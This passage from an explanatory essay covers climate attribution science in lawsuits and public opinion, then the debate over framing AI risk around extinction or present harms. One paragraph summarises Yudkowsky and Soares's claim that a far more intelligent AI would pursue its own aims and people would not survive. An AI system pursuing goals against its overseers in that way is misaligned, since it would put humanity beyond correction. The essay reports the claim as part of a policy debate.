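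Some disagreements about a company's share are about judgment rather than measurement. One is over when to start counting. Callahan and Mankin calculate that a producer of 5% of the world's emissions is responsible for $4.2 trillion of heat losses if the count starts in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, about when scientists reached a consensus on warming. Another is over whether the producer is responsible for fuel that drivers and power station operators chose to burn. The counterfactual is also odd, because it removes Chevron's oil and no other company sells more to replace it. Holding the rest of the oil trade constant is deliberate, but a defence lawyer would surely ask what customers would have bought instead. Callahan and Mankin also leave out the benefits of the fuel, arguing that a medicine's benefits do not excuse a maker who fails to warn of its side effects.

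### What plaintiffs have to prove

In many liability cases, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's actions. The county that includes Portland, Oregon, has sued oil companies over the 2021 heatwave, seeking about $50 billion according to Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors*. In its complaint, quoted in a presentation by Callahan and Mankin, the county calls the heat "a direct and foreseeable result" of the companies' decision to sell so much fossil fuel.

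Attribution research supports the narrower claim that the largest companies made heatwaves very slightly hotter and slightly more damaging. The five largest together added between 0.08 and 0.27°C to each of the four heatwaves that Callahan and Mankin examined. The heatwaves would have happened anyway, so a court could hold the companies liable for the added damage but could not find from this evidence that they caused the heatwaves.

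Towns in Puerto Rico have sued over the 2017 hurricanes. Their case is even harder to make, because the framework covers only heat and scientists are less confident about attributing storms. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) notes that, as of May 2025, only a small fraction of climate suits worldwide had succeeded and none had won damages of this kind. In one of the best-known successes, the Urgenda Foundation won a 2015 order requiring the Dutch government to cut emissions faster. That case relied on projected dangers and did not require attributing a past disaster.

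The case that came closest to testing an emitter's liability was also about future harm. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, lives in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake that has grown as a glacier melts. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, which has never operated there, under a law that protects property owners from threatened interference. He asked RWE to pay 0.47% of the cost of protecting the town from a flood, matching the company's estimated share of the world's industrial emissions.

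On 28 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim. The judges accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable under German law for dangers on the other side of the world. But based on their expert's evidence, they put the chance of a flood reaching Lliuya's house in the next thirty years at about 1%, and expected such a flood to do little damage. The claim failed because this risk was too low, so the judges did not have to decide how much of it was due to warming or to RWE.

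### Suncor v. Boulder County

American climate suits have mostly been stuck on the earlier question of whether a state court may decide them. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued the oil companies Suncor and Exxon Mobil in 2018 to recover local costs of climate change. KUNC's *Boulder's climate case gets its most consequential audience yet* (2026) reports that the case reached the US Supreme Court on 5 October 2026, after more than eight years in lower courts. There has still been no trial on what the companies' emissions did to Boulder.

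The companies argue that federal law blocks the claim because greenhouse gases cross every border and one state's courts cannot, in effect, regulate emissions worldwide. Boulder answers that it is seeking compensation for local damage, not trying to regulate emissions. Colorado's Supreme Court let the suit go ahead in 2025. The Trump administration has urged the U.S. Supreme Court to end it. *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (Thakore and Kim, 2026) describes tough questions at the hearing. The justices had also asked both sides to argue whether the Court could review the case this early.

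Better attribution would not settle this dispute, and part of the science helps the companies' case. Researchers can calculate Chevron's share of warming from its total emissions because the gas has the same effect wherever it is released. The companies rely on the same fact to argue that the problem is too global for Colorado law.

The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar suits go ahead, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, so the remaining eight justices could split evenly, which would leave the Colorado decision in force. The court usually finishes its term's cases by early July. Even if Boulder wins, it will still have to prove causation, and if it loses, the companies may never have to answer the evidence about damage. Many of the suits also accuse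 the companies of misleading the public, a claim for which old company documents are more useful than a climate model.

### Climate superfund laws

Some state legislatures have tried to avoid the difficulties of suing fossil fuel companies by billing them directly. These climate superfund laws are named after the federal programme that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste. Vermont passed the first in May 2024. It applies to companies whose fuels released more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases between 1995 and 2024. New York followed that December with a law to collect $75 billion over 25 years.

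Under such a law, the state divides a total cost among companies according to their emissions, and does not have to show that a company caused any particular flood. New York's legislators wrote their total into the law, while Vermont's told the state treasurer to work out what emissions have cost the state, so Vermont needs impact attribution more. Callahan and Mankin's manuscript was among the documents for Vermont's bill in February 2024, more than a year before it was published.

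Dividing costs in proportion to emissions is simple and seems reasonably accurate for large totals. Callahan and Mankin found that worldwide losses from heat rise almost in proportion to emissions, by about $834 billion for each percentage point of global emissions. They warn that this may not hold for a particular injury, which is not what the superfund laws address.

In May 2025 the US Justice Department sued both states over their laws, claiming that federal law overrides them. A broad ruling for Suncor would strengthen that claim. Republicans in Congress have also introduced bills to protect fossil fuel companies from climate suits.

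### The attack on the National Academies

Lawyers' interest in attribution research has made the researchers a political target. The former judge Alice Hill told Claims Journal that such evidence "could be very powerful" in a liability lawsuit. *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) described attacks on the field by allies of the fossil fuel industry. It was published in June 2026, a month before the National Academies released their report on attribution.

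Days after the release, Catenacci (2026) objected to the report's acknowledgments in *High-Profile Report Linking Extreme Weather to Human-Caused Climate Change*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon. The people thanked include a lawyer who is suing oil companies and researchers who have taken money from funders of such suits. Readers should know about these ties, but people thanked in a report do not necessarily shape its findings. The committee also declined to link the stuck jet stream pattern to emissions, a link that would have helped plaintiffs in heat cases.

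Critics had more reason to object to a separate document, a chapter on climate science in a reference manual for judges. The Academies and the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, published the manual on 31 December 2025. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2026) writes in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* that the chapter's sections on event attribution took more than 40% of their text from a 2020 law review article. The article's lead author, Michael Burger, also works with the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies. Pielke calls this ghost authorship, which is too strong, because the chapter's two named authors had written the article with Burger and were partly reusing their own work. But judges who consult a neutral handbook should know that someone on one side of the litigation helped write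 it.

The Federal Judicial Center withdrew the chapter after complaints of bias. President Trump then threatened the Academies' funding, and in August they agreed to review how the chapter was produced (Clark, 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*). Their presidents issued a statement supporting climate science at the same time. Later that month, 22 state attorneys general called the review a sham and questioned whether taxpayers should fund the Academies at all (Rosentreter, 2026, *22 state AGs question National Academies' taxpayer funding*).

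Climate scientists faced political pressure before event attribution existed. In 1989 the White House tried to weaken Hansen's testimony, which mostly described a model's projections. Now a finding about a past heatwave can cost a named company money, which gives the company's allies a reason to attack the scientists before a judge hears the evidence. The Academies could have avoided some of the trouble by keeping people with a stake in the lawsuits away from the judges' manual, but they could hardly have avoided all of it, since any sound report on attribution would have helped one side.

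## Whether attribution messages change minds

World Weather Attribution (WWA) said it worked fast partly because people would be readier to support emissions cuts if climate change felt more immediate. Researchers have tested this idea by studying the effects of several things that are easy to confuse: living through a wildfire, believing that climate change made it worse, reading that it did, and hearing a politician say so. Any one of these might change a person's views even if the others do not, and campaigners have little influence over the fire itself.

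### Living through extreme weather

The simplest method is to ask people whether they have been through a flood or heatwave and compare their views with everyone else's. In *Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather*, Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) did this in India, Britain and the United States. Of those who reported extreme weather in their area in the previous two years, 81% thought climate change had made such weather a lot or extremely more likely in 2023, compared with 46% of the rest.

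People who worry about the climate may notice and remember bad weather more than others do. *Actual Experience, Partisan Distortion and Recall of Wildfire Events* (Hui, Zhao and colleagues) found that Republicans were less likely than Democrats to recall smoke and wildfires, partly because the two groups believe different things about climate change. But when *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* (Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues, 2026) matched Americans to weather records for their counties, Republicans in the sample were slightly more likely than Democrats to have had a recorded extreme event nearby (48.2% to 43.4%).

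Better studies use official records and interview the same people more than once. Visconti and Young (2024), in *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change*, used an online panel of Americans who answered the same question in 2010, 2012 and 2014, with five possible answers ranging from "this is not a real issue" to a call for immediate action. They measured how much answers changed among people whose county had a federally declared disaster for the first time, then subtracted the change among people whose counties had no disaster. This removes any constant difference between the two groups, such as fire-prone counties having more Republicans. It assumes that the two groups' views would have moved in parallel without the disasters, as they had beforehand.

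First exposure to a fire moved people 0.08 points towards action on the five-point scale, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.155. Floods, hurricanes and severe storms had no detectable effect. The fire result only just passes the usual statistical test, and with four kinds of disaster tested, there was nearly a one in five chance that at least one would pass even if none had an effect. The fire effect had disappeared by the next survey. Visconti and Young describe this as one year after first exposure, but the surveys were two years apart, so it is unclear exactly when the effect faded.

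Gazmararian and Milner, in *Experience and self-interest*, analysed the same panel and got stronger results. They compared counties that economists expect to lose income from warming by late this century with counties that face little damage or may gain. In the vulnerable counties, a wildfire raised support for climate action by 4 percentage points, and unusual heat in the week before the survey raised it by 2. Neither had any effect in the other counties. Hurricanes, storms and floods again had no effect. Visconti and Young averaged over both kinds of county, which would dilute an effect found in only one. The two teams also scored the answers differently.

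They report that the change lasted up to two years. In other research they cite, the effect of hot weather on belief in climate change lasted 12 days, the effect of Hurricane Ian lasted one to six months, and effects in a few European studies lasted several years. They also cite a review of 73 studies. The studies often found no effect, and their methods differed so much that the results are hard to combine.

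Researchers also disagree about who responds. Gazmararian and Milner found the change among sceptics and undecided people, but not among those already convinced. The 2035 Initiative's *Wildfires make Democrats but not Republicans more likely to vote for climate* summarises research by Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger, who found that nearby wildfires increased votes for environmental measures in Democratic areas but not in Republican ones. The summary concludes that experience moves only voters who already accept climate science. Results for whole areas cannot establish that. The people who changed their votes in a Democratic area may have been its undecided voters, which would make the two findings compatible.

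### Believing that climate change was to blame

A disaster might change people's views only if they connect it with climate change. Researchers use the term subjective attribution for a person's belief that climate change contributed to an event, whether or not scientific evidence supports it. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of subjective attribution, used a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much climate change had increased the impact of six kinds of extreme weather in their country over recent decades. The average rating was 3.80. Participants also reported how much they supported five climate policies.

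People with higher subjective attribution supported the policies more, for every type of weather studied. Exposure, which Cologna and colleagues modelled as the share of a country's population affected by floods, heatwaves and other hazards in an average year, mattered much less. For five of the seven hazards, it did not predict support. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in those more exposed to heavy rain, but neither link remained after the researchers controlled for a country's land area and its general level of belief in climate change.

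The survey was anonymous, so the researchers knew only which country each person lived in. They counted someone whose house had flooded as no more exposed than anyone else in the same country. The weak results for exposure therefore provide little evidence about how a flood affects its victims.

The stronger result, for subjective attribution, is a correlation, so it does not show that blaming climate change for the weather makes people support climate policy. Cologna and colleagues point out that causation may run the other way, since people who already favour climate policy may be quicker to blame a storm on climate change. Both opinions could also depend on whether people believe in climate change, which the survey did not measure. Someone who thinks climate change is a hoax will deny that it worsened a flood and will also oppose a carbon tax.

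An invented example shows how large a misleading correlation can be. Suppose 60 people in a hundred accept climate change, and of these, 80% blame it for extreme weather and 80% support a climate policy. Of the other 40, 20% blame it and 20% support the policy. Suppose also that blaming climate change has no effect on support within either group. Then 56 people blame it, of whom 40 (71%) support the policy, and 44 don't, of whom 16 (36%) support it. A survey would find a gap of 35 points, even though persuading more people to blame climate change for extreme weather would not increase support.

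To find out whether subjective attribution matters in itself, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or change their beliefs in an experiment. Some evidence suggests that it affects how people respond to a disaster. Cologna and colleagues cite a British study in which experience of flooding made people feel more threatened by climate change only if they blamed climate change for the floods. Their own results do not consistently support this. High subjective attribution was associated with a stronger link between a country's exposure and a person's support for climate policy for heatwaves and tropical cyclones, but a weaker link for river floods, droughts and wildfires. People with high subjective attribution already supported climate policy, so exposure may not have raised their support much further.

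Most of this research relies on what people say they support. Wyss and colleagues instead gave 1,451 Americans a series of choices between a larger bonus payment and lower carbon emissions. The choices affected real emissions, because the researchers traded emission certificates to match them. Each payment and emissions figure stayed hidden until a participant moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could also measure how long people looked at each one. The odds of a climate-friendly choice were about twice as high for Democrats as for Republicans, and recent extreme weather in a person's county did not detectably change the gap. People who more strongly attributed extreme weather to climate change looked longer at the emissions, even after allowing for party, and made more climate-friendly choices. This makes it less likely that the link exists only in survey answers, but it is still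 a correlation.

Subjective attribution can also be wrong. *Comparing public and scientific extreme event attribution to climate change* (Zanocco, Mote and colleagues, 2024) reports a September 2021 survey of 1,071 Americans, who rated how confident they were that climate change was behind increases in five kinds of weather. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were 3.26 for wildfires, 3.05 for extreme heat, 2.91 for heavy rain and floods, 2.86 for hurricanes and 2.73 for tornadoes. The order is roughly sensible, except that wildfires rank above heat. But the differences are small, while scientists are far more confident about heat than about tornadoes.

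On average, people's confidence in attributing extreme weather to climate change roughly matched the National Academies' 2016 ratings for only two of the five types of weather. Democrats matched the scientists less often than other people did, presumably because many were confident about all five. Republicans were less confident on average, but those who said extreme weather had harmed them were more confident than other Republicans. A campaign that makes people more confident about every type may therefore gain supporters while making some people's beliefs less accurate.

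### Reading that climate change was to blame

Randomised experiments assign people by chance to read that climate change made a heatwave more likely, so earlier beliefs cannot explain the average difference between groups. The University of Oxford's *Turning extreme weather events into teachable moments for climate action* (2021) reported that researchers there had found event attribution could be an effective way to engage the public. Later experiments support using it to inform people, but provide much less evidence that it wins support for policy.

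For *Communicating the links between climate change and heat waves* (2024), Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues recruited 3,902 Americans after the July 2023 heatwave. One group read about cheetahs, and another read a description of the heatwave that did not mention climate change. Six more groups read the same description with differently worded statements that climate change had made the heat more likely. The standard wording, "at least 5 times more likely", came from the Climate Shift Index.

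Before reading anything, 53% of participants thought climate change had made the heatwave a lot or extremely more likely. The standard wording raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with the cheetah text, and "400% more likely", which means the same thing, raised it by 6. The standard wording did not increase support for government action to protect people from heat, but a version that said such a heatwave used to come once in five years and now came at least once a year increased it slightly.

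The researchers also asked people whether climate change would cause more heatwaves over the next 20 years. This matters to anyone who hopes that evidence of present damage will make people take future damage more seriously. The other texts about the heatwave all strengthened this belief a little, but the standard wording had no detectable effect. That exception may be due to chance, since merely describing the heatwave seems to have been enough to strengthen the belief.

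Their 2026 experiment was larger, with 10,813 people in India, Britain and the United States. Everyone except the cheetah group read a paragraph about the dangers of heatwaves and floods. For four groups, the paragraph ended by saying that, according to scientists, climate change had made either heatwaves or floods at least "3 times" or "200%" more likely in 2023. The share who thought climate change had made extreme weather a lot or extremely more likely rose by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points compared with the cheetah group. Neither the wording nor the type of weather made a significant difference, so the small advantage of percentages in the earlier experiment did not reappear.

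The table gives the largest effect that any of the four messages had on each outcome. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Largest effect |
|---|---|
| Belief that climate change made extreme weather more likely | 0.14 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.06 |
| Support for government action on climate change | 0.03 |
| Clicking a link to WWA's website | None detected |

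An effect of 0.03 is tiny. If answers followed a bell curve, it would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Only the two heatwave messages had this effect, and it came entirely from the British participants. 3.2% of participants clicked the link.

Simply reading about extreme weather produced part of the effect on belief. The paragraph without its final sentence raised belief by 0.06, so the final sentence, about climate change, added about 0.08 in the best case. Messages about floods also strengthened beliefs about heatwaves, and vice versa. People seem to have adjusted a general opinion about climate and weather rather than learned a fact about floods. It may be better that they did not learn the statement about floods as a fact, because attribution studies usually examine one event at a time and do not support so broad a claim about a whole year's floods.

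A five-point gain is still respectable for one sentence, especially since 65% of participants already held the belief. The messages worked best on people who had doubted the link, and some worked better on those who had heard little about extreme weather in the news. In India, where 82% already believed it, only one of the four messages had a significant effect. The researchers measured belief immediately after people read the text, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. They also note that they didn't write the messages to build support for policy.

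Neither experiment compared a message about present damage with one about future damage. The comparison groups read about cheetahs or weather, so the results cannot show whether campaigners persuade more people by linking a recent heatwave to climate change than by projecting future heatwaves. Thomas-Walters and colleagues suggest testing messages about harm to future generations, which would come closer to answering that question.

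### When a politician makes the link

*Extreme weather events and the politics of climate change attribution* (Hai and Perlman, 2022) analysed press releases from members of the US Congress and found that politicians had become only slightly more willing to connect disasters with climate change. To find out why so many held back, Hai and Perlman ran a survey experiment on a representative sample of American adults. When a politician linked wildfires to climate change, Republicans judged that politician less capable of dealing with weather disasters and became less supportive of efforts to protect people from similar disasters.

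The second reaction is more worrying because firebreaks and evacuation plans save lives whatever caused the fire, so a Republican who doubts climate change has just as much reason to want them. Raju, Boyd and Otto had warned that blaming the climate could let officials neglect such protection. In Hai and Perlman's experiment, it was voters who backed protection less once a politician had tied it to climate change.

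Thomas-Walters and colleagues looked for a backlash in both their experiments and found none. In 2024, the effects on the Americans most dismissive of climate change were sometimes too small to detect, but never negative. They note that some earlier research had found a backlash among sceptics. The speaker is an obvious explanation for the different results, since Thomas-Walters and colleagues' messages began with "Scientists say" and Hai and Perlman's came from a politician. But the experiments also measured different things. Someone can accept a little more of the science and still think less of a politician who brings it up during a fire. A proper test would give the same message to different speakers and measure the same outcomes.

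The choice of speaker matters in other ways too. Thomas-Walters and colleagues cite research in which people found messages about extreme weather and climate change more credible from the government than from a nonprofit. That is awkward for a field whose best-known publicists include the nonprofit Climate Central. A governor may have more authority than a campaign group, but also more to lose if delivering such a message makes the state's Republicans trust the governor less to fight fires.

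### Is distance the main obstacle?

The case for talking about present damage draws on psychological distance, the sense that climate change will happen later, somewhere else and to other people. Cologna and colleagues write that this sense of distance may help explain why societies have done so little about climate change. In one version of the theory, people think of a distant danger in the abstract, and a vivid experience moves them more than statistics because it makes the danger concrete. If this is right, campaigners should gain support by showing people that climate change is already doing harm.

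Many people do see the harm as distant. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, surveyed 1,068 Americans in April 2026. It found that 68% expected global warming to do at least moderate harm to future generations, but only 45% expected it to harm themselves that much. Yet 66% were at least somewhat worried about it, while 47% thought it was harming people in the United States "right now", so at least 19% of the sample were worried without believing that Americans were already being harmed.

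Gazmararian and Milner tried to test the theory worldwide, with surveys of 148,712 people in 137 countries. About 5% named climate change when asked about the greatest risks in their daily lives. Unusually severe heat or fire raised that share by about half a percentage point, and only in the most vulnerable places. These events did not affect people's fear of cooking accidents or their opinion of artificial intelligence, so they had not simply made everyone more anxious. Gazmararian and Milner conclude that such shocks make global warming seem a present danger.

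This is fair evidence that experience can make people think of climate change as a present danger. But the surveys did not measure whether people blamed climate change for the heat or how near the danger felt. Distance alone also cannot explain why the effect was limited to vulnerable places, because a local heatwave is just as near in a region with little to lose. Gazmararian and Milner argue that people respond out of self-interest, when the shock hurts them and they can expect worse.

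Experience may also do more to strengthen existing beliefs than to create new ones. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* draws on accounts from hikers affected by wildfires on the Pacific Crest Trail in the western United States. Nearly all already believed in climate change. Many first said the fires had not changed their attitudes, then explained that the fires had confirmed or intensified them. Several blamed poor forest management for the fires. Long-distance hikers are not typical of the public, but their accounts show that someone can be affected by a wildfire and still not see climate change as its main cause.

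The message experiments are a more direct test of what campaigners can do. The messages persuaded some people that climate change was already affecting the weather, but support for policy hardly changed. This does not refute the theory, because the messages may have changed that belief too little to produce a large change in support. The experiments do suggest that adding an attribution figure to a news story does little to make climate change feel near.

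Cologna and colleagues' survey contains better evidence that something besides distance keeps people from supporting climate policies. Most participants thought climate change had already worsened the weather in their own countries. 82% very much supported protecting forests and 75% more sustainable energy, but only 29% very much supported higher taxes on fossil fuels and 22% taxes on carbon-intensive foods. Their sense of how near the problem was cannot explain those differences, because it was the same for every policy. The obvious explanation is that people dislike paying. Campaigners who convince an audience that climate change is already here would still need to persuade it to accept a fuel tax.

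### How many Americans see harm now

If attribution science had changed American opinion on a large scale, the share of Americans who think global warming is already harming people should have risen as the science improved. It did rise for a time. The survey by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, which began in 2008, first found a majority in 2021, when 55% said people in the United States were being harmed "right now", as Zhang reported for the news site Truthout. But the survey found only 44% in autumn 2025 and 47% in April 2026, a difference within the margin of error.

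The share therefore fell as attribution became faster and more ambitious. Climate Central began publishing its daily index in 2022, and the first rapid estimate of heatwave deaths came out in 2025. Attribution may still have had an effect, since the share might have fallen further without it, but the decline makes it hard to credit the scientists with the earlier rise.

The rise had other likely causes. The 2021 survey followed a summer of disasters, including the Pacific Northwest heatwave. WWA's finding that the heat was "virtually impossible" without climate change made many headlines, but people had also seen the heat and fires for themselves. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a similar group of Americans who went through that summer without hearing about the attribution studies. The survey has no such group, so it can't show how much the studies contributed to the rise.

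News coverage probably matters as well, because people can't learn from attribution studies they never hear about. In the Yale and George Mason survey, the share of people who came across climate change in the media at least once a month fell from a peak of 57% in 2021 or 2022 to 39% in April 2026. But journalists may cover climate change less when their audiences lose interest, so the decline could be partly an effect of changing opinion.

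Americans disagreed along political lines about present harm before rapid attribution began. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* cites a 2010 Gallup survey in which 74% of liberals but only 30% of conservatives agreed that the effects of global warming were already occurring. In March 2026, only a fifth of Republicans and people who lean Republican told the Pew Research Center that climate change was harming people, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). The two surveys asked different questions of differently defined groups, so they do not show that conservatives have become more sceptical, but a large majority on the American right remained unpersuaded of present harm after more than a decade of rapid attribution studies.

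## The turn towards present harms in AI risk advocacy

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories were asking governments to act on a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building some of the most capable systems.

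### The charge of distraction

Other researchers thought such warnings distracted from harm AI was already doing. Two weeks before the statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, criticised Hinton's earlier warnings and an open letter in which Elon Musk and others called for a temporary halt to AI development. They wrote that the risks of AI "are real and here now, not in a science fiction future".

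In a June editorial, Nature's editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They argued that talk of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also complained that this talk let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American that year, pointing to wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography.

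Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that the critics wanted to push the question of extinction aside or into the distant future. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued for a middle position, taking the risk of catastrophe seriously while also discussing present harms.

Much of this dispute was about how large the risk of extinction is. A serious risk deserves attention even if other problems get somewhat less, while any attention to a fanciful one is wasted. Evidence about distraction cannot establish how large the risk is, but it can show whether attention to extinction reduces attention to other problems.

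Government actions in 2023 give some support to both sides. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks, so the extinction statement had not stopped the US government from addressing present harms. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four discussions of risk were about catastrophe. The organisers said that existing international bodies were better placed to deal with current harms.

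Climate advocates never had to overcome this kind of division. Hansen spoke about both present warming and future heatwaves, and the scientists who later attributed heatwaves to emissions mostly accepted the projections too. When climate campaigners began citing present damage, they were adding evidence for a danger they already feared. In AI, many of the people documenting present harms thought the fear of extinction was mistaken, or useful mainly to AI companies. An advocate who fears extinction and starts talking about wrongful arrests is joining an argument that other people began, and some of those people don't want the advocate to join.

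Bender and Hanna remain critical of warnings about existential risk. In May 2026 they devoted an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. They described the panel as the latest stop in his "descent into doomerism" (Bender and Hanna, 2026). Sanders is best known for attacking economic inequality, so he was an advocate for present concerns who had moved towards the argument about extinction.

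### Three experiments on distraction

The best evidence on whether warnings of extinction distract the public from AI's immediate harms comes from three online experiments that two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran between February and June 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the results. The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

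Participants in three groups read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would not differ between groups.

Participants then rated several possible effects of AI. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in the second experiment they asked participants how likely each effect was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment used all three questions. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating compared with the control group.

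| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Both increases in the top row of the table, and the increase of 0.18 below them, remain significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm and, if anything, more capable of immediate harm too.

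The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. After the correction, this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and in the larger third experiment the estimate was slightly positive. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, though their results do not rule out a small effect.

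In the third experiment, participants in every group thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. That is odd if they took extinction literally, and it suggests that many had not thought hard about what it would mean.

The experiments tested only part of what the critics had claimed. Nature's editors were worried about governments and companies as well as public opinion, and officials with limited time for meetings are under more pressure to choose between present harms and future risks than people completing a survey. The experiments also used only five headlines, so they can't show what years of such coverage would do.

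Hoes and Gilardi also did not report whether reading about immediate harms raised or lowered concern about catastrophe. This reverse test matters more for anyone thinking of leading with present harms. One group in their study did read about immediate harms, and they have made their data public, so another researcher could estimate the effect.

### A wider audience for the extinction argument

Since 2025, many advocates who fear an AI catastrophe have shifted from addressing experts and officials to addressing the general public. A smaller number have also started to lead with present harms. The two changes often happen together, but an organisation can address the public without leading with present harms.

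For about a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The campaign group ControlAI now sponsors videos by popular creators, including an episode of the science show SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says there is a "massive awareness gap with the public".

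Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also changed their audience but not their argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they work, for years treated persuading the public as a distraction, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. In 2025 they published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies cannot choose precisely what the AI systems they train will pursue, so a system far more intelligent than people would pursue aims of its own, and people would not survive. They want governments to agree to stop anyone from building such a system.

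Like Schneider's case in 1989, this argument relies mainly on how a system works rather than on damage already done. But Schneider could start with measures such as energy efficiency, which would be worthwhile even if he was wrong about the climate. Halting the most advanced AI would be very costly if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong, so they have to persuade people that the danger is real and extreme.

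That is also the best reason for them to lead with extinction. Someone worried about a child's chatbot will probably want safer chatbots, and might be satisfied once the company adds parental controls. Only a danger on the scale Yudkowsky and Soares describe would justify a worldwide halt. An advocate who talks about jobs while mainly fearing extinction also risks looking dishonest when the audience finds out.

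Some people do respond to the argument when they hear it at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended an event about the book at Harvard University in March 2026, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. The median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

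These people had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and 93% agreed before it began that reducing the risk should be a global priority. There was also no comparison group. The results are weak evidence of how a stranger would react to the book's title on a poster, but they do count against the idea that newcomers simply recoil from the subject.

### The case for leading with jobs and children

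In November 2025, researchers at three campaign and policy organisations argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) that AI risk advocacy should not start with extinction. One of the three, the Centre for Future Generations, says on its page for the paper that strategies centred on existential risk "have not produced sustained mobilization". The paper gives three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and they engage more readily with things that affect their own lives.

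Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion by showing a full nuclear war, something that had never happened. They answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, a future catastrophe can move people as long as something recognisably similar has already happened.

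They do not want campaigners to forget about catastrophe. They hope that anger over, for instance, suicides linked to chatbots could lead to laws on safety testing and independent audits that would also help against larger dangers. They admit that this anger might instead produce only age limits and warning labels.

Some campaigners openly use present harms to bring people into the AI risk movement. John Sherman, who runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now, told Transformer that his primary concern was existential risk, but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants the movement to embrace parents and people who oppose data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He regards these issues as symptoms of a small group of investors and executives gaining too much power.

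The commentator Anton Leicht opposes this strategy. He worries that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns, which he calls an "omnicause", would eventually drop existential risk, because popular proposals are not necessarily good policy. He thinks the advocates' main strengths are their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both.

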